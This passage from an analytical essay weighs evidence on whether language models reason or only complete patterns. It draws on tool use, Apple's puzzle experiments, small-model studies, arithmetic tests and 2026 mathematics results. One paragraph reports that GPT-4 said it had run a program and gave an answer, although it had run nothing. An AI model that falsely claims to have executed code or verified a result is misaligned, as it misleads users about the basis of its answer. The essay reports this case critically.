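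This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a small lookup table could also apply the 2,027 given rules. The experiment shows that finiteness is no obstacle, but it doesn't show that Gemini would find the right procedure for an unfamiliar problem. The results on 3-SAT suggest that learned procedures may well fail on longer problems. That would be a better premise for Piad Morffis than the one about automata, but it concerns what training produces, so experiments have to settle it, and better training might fix the failures.

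### What a model gains by running code

A model that can run code doesn't need to do a long calculation token by token. For the formula with 60 variables, it can write a few lines of code that pass the formula to a solver, then read the result. The computer's speed and memory then limit the calculation, rather than the number of tokens. For this reason, Jonathan Marcus thought writing code was probably the skill with the greatest potential.

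Tools don't remove Piad Morffis's worry about chance, since the model can call them at the wrong moment or give them the wrong input. Language Log's *LLMs can't reason?* (2023) covers a similar objection from another critic, that the model has to choose the tool and translate the problem into the tool's language. Translation is difficult even with a low error rate. A formula with 260 clauses has 780 entries, and a model with an independent 99.9% chance of copying each entry correctly has only about a 46% chance of copying the whole formula correctly.

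Good design can remove much of this risk. If the formula is already in a file, the program can read it directly, so the model copies nothing. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, a short program can check them against the original. A report that no solution exists is harder to trust, because a miscopied formula can lack a solution when the original has one.

A mistake in Jonathan Marcus's own test shows how badly a decision to use a tool can go wrong. When he let GPT-4 show its working on the four-number problem, it wrote a program, told him it had run it, and gave four numbers with the right total. He counted this as a success for code until a commenter questioned it. He then found that GPT-4 had not run anything, and when he ran the program himself, it found a different correct set. GPT-4's answer was probably a lucky guess. There are 230,300 ways to choose four numbers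 from his list of 50, and all the totals lie between 4 and 400, so a typical target has hundreds of solutions. This was not a fair test of a model with tools, because GPT-4 had no way to run code in that conversation, but it is a good reason to check the record of what ran.

People also disagree about whether to judge a model with tools or the model alone. One commenter on the same post argued that a system which has ChatGPT write a program and then runs it is technically still a language model, limited only by its hardware. Another replied that "language model" normally means the neural network alone. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, take the broader view in a dispute over puzzles on which reasoning models' performance collapses. They describe the collapse as an "agentic gap", a limit on what the models could do in the experiment, not on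 how well they reason.

The model with its tools is clearly what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a system. If the question is whether the network itself reasons, the solver should get the credit for the search. The model still has to recognise that a problem about, say, hospital rotas can be written as a logic formula, write the formula correctly, and interpret the result. Most people would call that reasoning when a person does it, even though the person never does the search.

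## What experiments and recent results show

A model that completes patterns and a model that reasons will often give the same answers to familiar problems, so only some experiments can tell them apart. Pattern completion should fail on problems unlike the training text and get worse as problems become larger than the examples in it. A model that has learned an algorithm should do better on both kinds of problem, and its intermediate steps should match the algorithm's. Its accuracy will still fall on long problems if each step carries a small risk of error, so the location of mistakes matters as well as their number.

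### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight discs. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The fourth puzzle was Blocks World, the restacking problem that Kambhampati used.

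"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on puzzles of increasing size, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and in the Tower of Hanoi this began at seven or eight discs. Near that point, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

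The most damaging result came when the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt. The models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same problem size. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author, told Gary Marcus in a message quoted in Communications of the ACM that the models' process, judging by their written thoughts, "is not logical and intelligent". He said he was not claiming that people have no limits.

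Familiarity also seemed to matter more than length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That explanation is consistent with pattern completion, though River Crossing also offers more choices at each move.

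### Output limits, people and code

Flaws in the experiment caused some of the original failures. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the simulator counted those attempts as failures. He also calculated that listing Tower of Hanoi moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a model with 64,000 tokens runs out of room at 12 or 13 discs. But most models failed before nine discs, as he acknowledges. He attributes this to models cutting long answers short, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That can't explain an illegal move near the beginning of a list.

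The Apple researchers revised *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to drop the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs, but the collapse remained. The revised paper reports that the first mistake with eight discs came around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. The researchers also tried supplying the procedure for Checker Jumping, in case the models had gained nothing from seeing the Tower of Hanoi procedure because they already knew it. This didn't help either.

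The researchers also reran R1 at temperature zero, which removes random sampling and so tests Piad Morffis's premise about chance. R1 then collapsed at eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with sampling. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks instead of 30. So chance was not the main cause of the failures, and it helped in two of the four puzzles.

Accumulating errors explain part of the collapse. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that error rate, a model would succeed 43% of the time with seven discs and 3% with nine, which would look like a sudden collapse even though nothing about the model had changed. But if the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move regardless of the number of discs. Claude's first mistake came after move 100 with ten discs and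 before move 50 with twelve.

Khan and colleagues criticize the experiment for having no human comparison. Marcus grants that many people also fail with eight discs, but says they often fail for lack of memory, an excuse that doesn't apply to a computer. His objection concerns the models' reliability and doesn't show that they are imitating reasoning.

Results change a great deal when models can write code. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and nearly all of their programs were correct, though he ran few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a textbook exercise. Khan and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes labelled solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first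 plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the fault and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, an ordinary model with the same tool, carried out a wrong plan without detecting the error. One case per model doesn't prove much, but o4-mini tested a plan and abandoned it, which is hard to describe as reproducing a stored program.

Newer models can also follow much longer procedures unaided. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, then counted the steps each could carry out. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without a chain of thought. R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The task was not the Tower of Hanoi, so the numbers don't apply to it directly, but a limit that varies this much between models from the same year is probably not fundamental.

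Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report that the collapse persists on nine puzzles, with models that include GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Their paper deserves little weight. They assume that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, which is wrong for a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with each disc. Their worked example of measuring four litres with two jugs also fails, ending with two litres in one jug and five in the other. However, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, which suggests that OpenAI had not published a retest.

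Apple's results therefore support the claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable. They don't establish a permanent limit.

### The "mirage" study

Apple's researchers could only guess what their models had seen in training. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on letter-string puzzles. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the string in between.

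The models got everything right on combinations of operations from the training data. Their score fell to 0.01% on a combination that the researchers had held back, even though the models had seen its individual operations, and to zero when the test included an operation they had never seen. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

The errors, more than the scores, show that the chain of thought was pattern completion, at least in these models. The two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always got the final answer right and the intermediate string wrong, presumably because they wrote the string for the order they had trained on.

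The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects to extending this to large models. He thinks reasoning requires choosing between approaches, and that real reasoning models do this in language, with phrases like "wait, what if we tried". He calls the letter puzzles computation because they have one fixed procedure and no room for a change of mind. He also thinks the model, which he puts at about 600,000 parameters, is too small to show anything about reasoning. He adds that the study never compares models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their field.

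The objection about size is now somewhat weaker. In the current version of the study, the researchers report similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that they fine-tuned on the same kind of puzzle. The objection about the task still stands. Training on only two operations, in a handful of combinations, gives a model little basis for learning that operations can be combined freely, while a large model's training text contains a vast number of procedures.

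Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which is weaker than it may appear. If *B* is the largest possible error on a question and Δ measures how far the test questions differ from the training questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as training data grows.

This upper bound shows that error can't rise much when the questions are similar, but not that error must rise when they differ. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is at least *B*, which was already the maximum.

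The study supports the imitation claim for small models with narrow training. It gives little support to the claim about limits, because fine-tuning fixed the failure even when only about 0.015% of the examples used the missing combination.

### Arithmetic

Addition is a good test because everyone knows the algorithm and long random numbers almost never appear in the training data. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers and write only the answer. They gave each model 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and all the other models became less accurate as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

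Many mistakes came from carrying a one when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to judge each carry before it has worked through the columns that produce it, and these totals are the closest to the cutoff for carrying. The mistakes were largely independent of one another. About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10 in a random sum, so a model that got only 2% of those columns wrong would make carrying errors in about 32% of 100-digit sums and look incompetent at long addition, even though it judged nearly every carry correctly.

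Small models don't seem to multiply by the school method either. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that when small Qwen models got one of the lower digits of a product wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one. A carrying error of one would change the parity. The models seem to track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

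The newest models do much better, at least when they can write out their working. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test that its author updated in June 2026, consists of seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 up to a pair of nine-digit numbers. GPT-3.5 Turbo got two right, according to the 2025 results in *Are LLMs any good at mental math?*. In 2026 the author asked each question five times, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The comparison is rough because a rounding error made the expected answer to the hardest question wrong in 2025, and the author did not rerun the older models. The nine-digit pair, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is also such an obvious choice that its product may be in the training data.

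These results weaken the claim that models are unreliable, at least for models that can work in steps. They can't refute the claim about limits, because there are always numbers longer than the ones tested.

### The mathematics of 2026

Recent results in mathematics count against Piad Morffis's conclusion that language models often fail at deep logical deduction. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". This refutes the claim of unreliability for problems of this kind. It doesn't address the claim about limits, and it doesn't settle the imitation claim, because a correct final answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

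OpenAI's October release is stronger evidence against the view that models only imitate. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in "New Math from OpenAI" that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it posted results for roughly one in eleven. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error.

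This model solved some new problems, which refutes the version of the imitation claim that predicts it would fail on them. The sign error shows that the model is still somewhat unreliable. The results again do not affect the claim about limits.

A sceptic can still argue that the models recombine what they have read, though mathematicians also recombine known techniques. In mid-2026, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* described models as especially good at finding obscure references and patiently trying well-worn techniques on new problems. In one case, a model carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had identified but found too tedious. Even so, a guess backed by a valid proof passes Kambhampati's own test for reasoning.

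### Right answers from wrong processes

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine described Kambhampati's different explanation for the success of reasoning models. He compares a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory. The words help bring up something useful but don't have to describe how the answer was produced. His group found that replacing a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce its accuracy on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps open reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer.

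This is good evidence against treating the chain of thought as a faithful record, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't reason, because it may reason inside the network. By the same figures, 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect.

A model that gives the right number for the wrong reason may fail on the next question. A checked proof avoids this problem because it contains the reasons for its conclusion. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck told Quanta that the model reasoned "like a human would", without Lean. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, so outsiders can check the proof but not Bubeck's description. Melanie Mitchell is concerned about questions outside mathematics and code, where there is often no such check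 and people need the right answer to come from the right process.

Researchers have to look inside a model to see whether it carries out an algorithm, and this is easiest with small models. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a study of models trained to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. With standard training, models of two to 12 layers all got less than 1% right. They did not learn to store the intermediate results that later digits depend on.

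The researchers then gave a two-layer model the extra training goal of keeping track of the running sums, and it reached 99% accuracy, according to UChicago Computer Science's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*. A network of the same size had failed completely without that goal, so the obstacle was what the network learned, not how much it could compute in one forward pass. This is a clear case of a transformer getting right answers by keeping the intermediate values an algorithm needs. But the researchers chose those values and trained the model to keep them, so the result doesn't show that a large commercial model finds such a procedure by itself.
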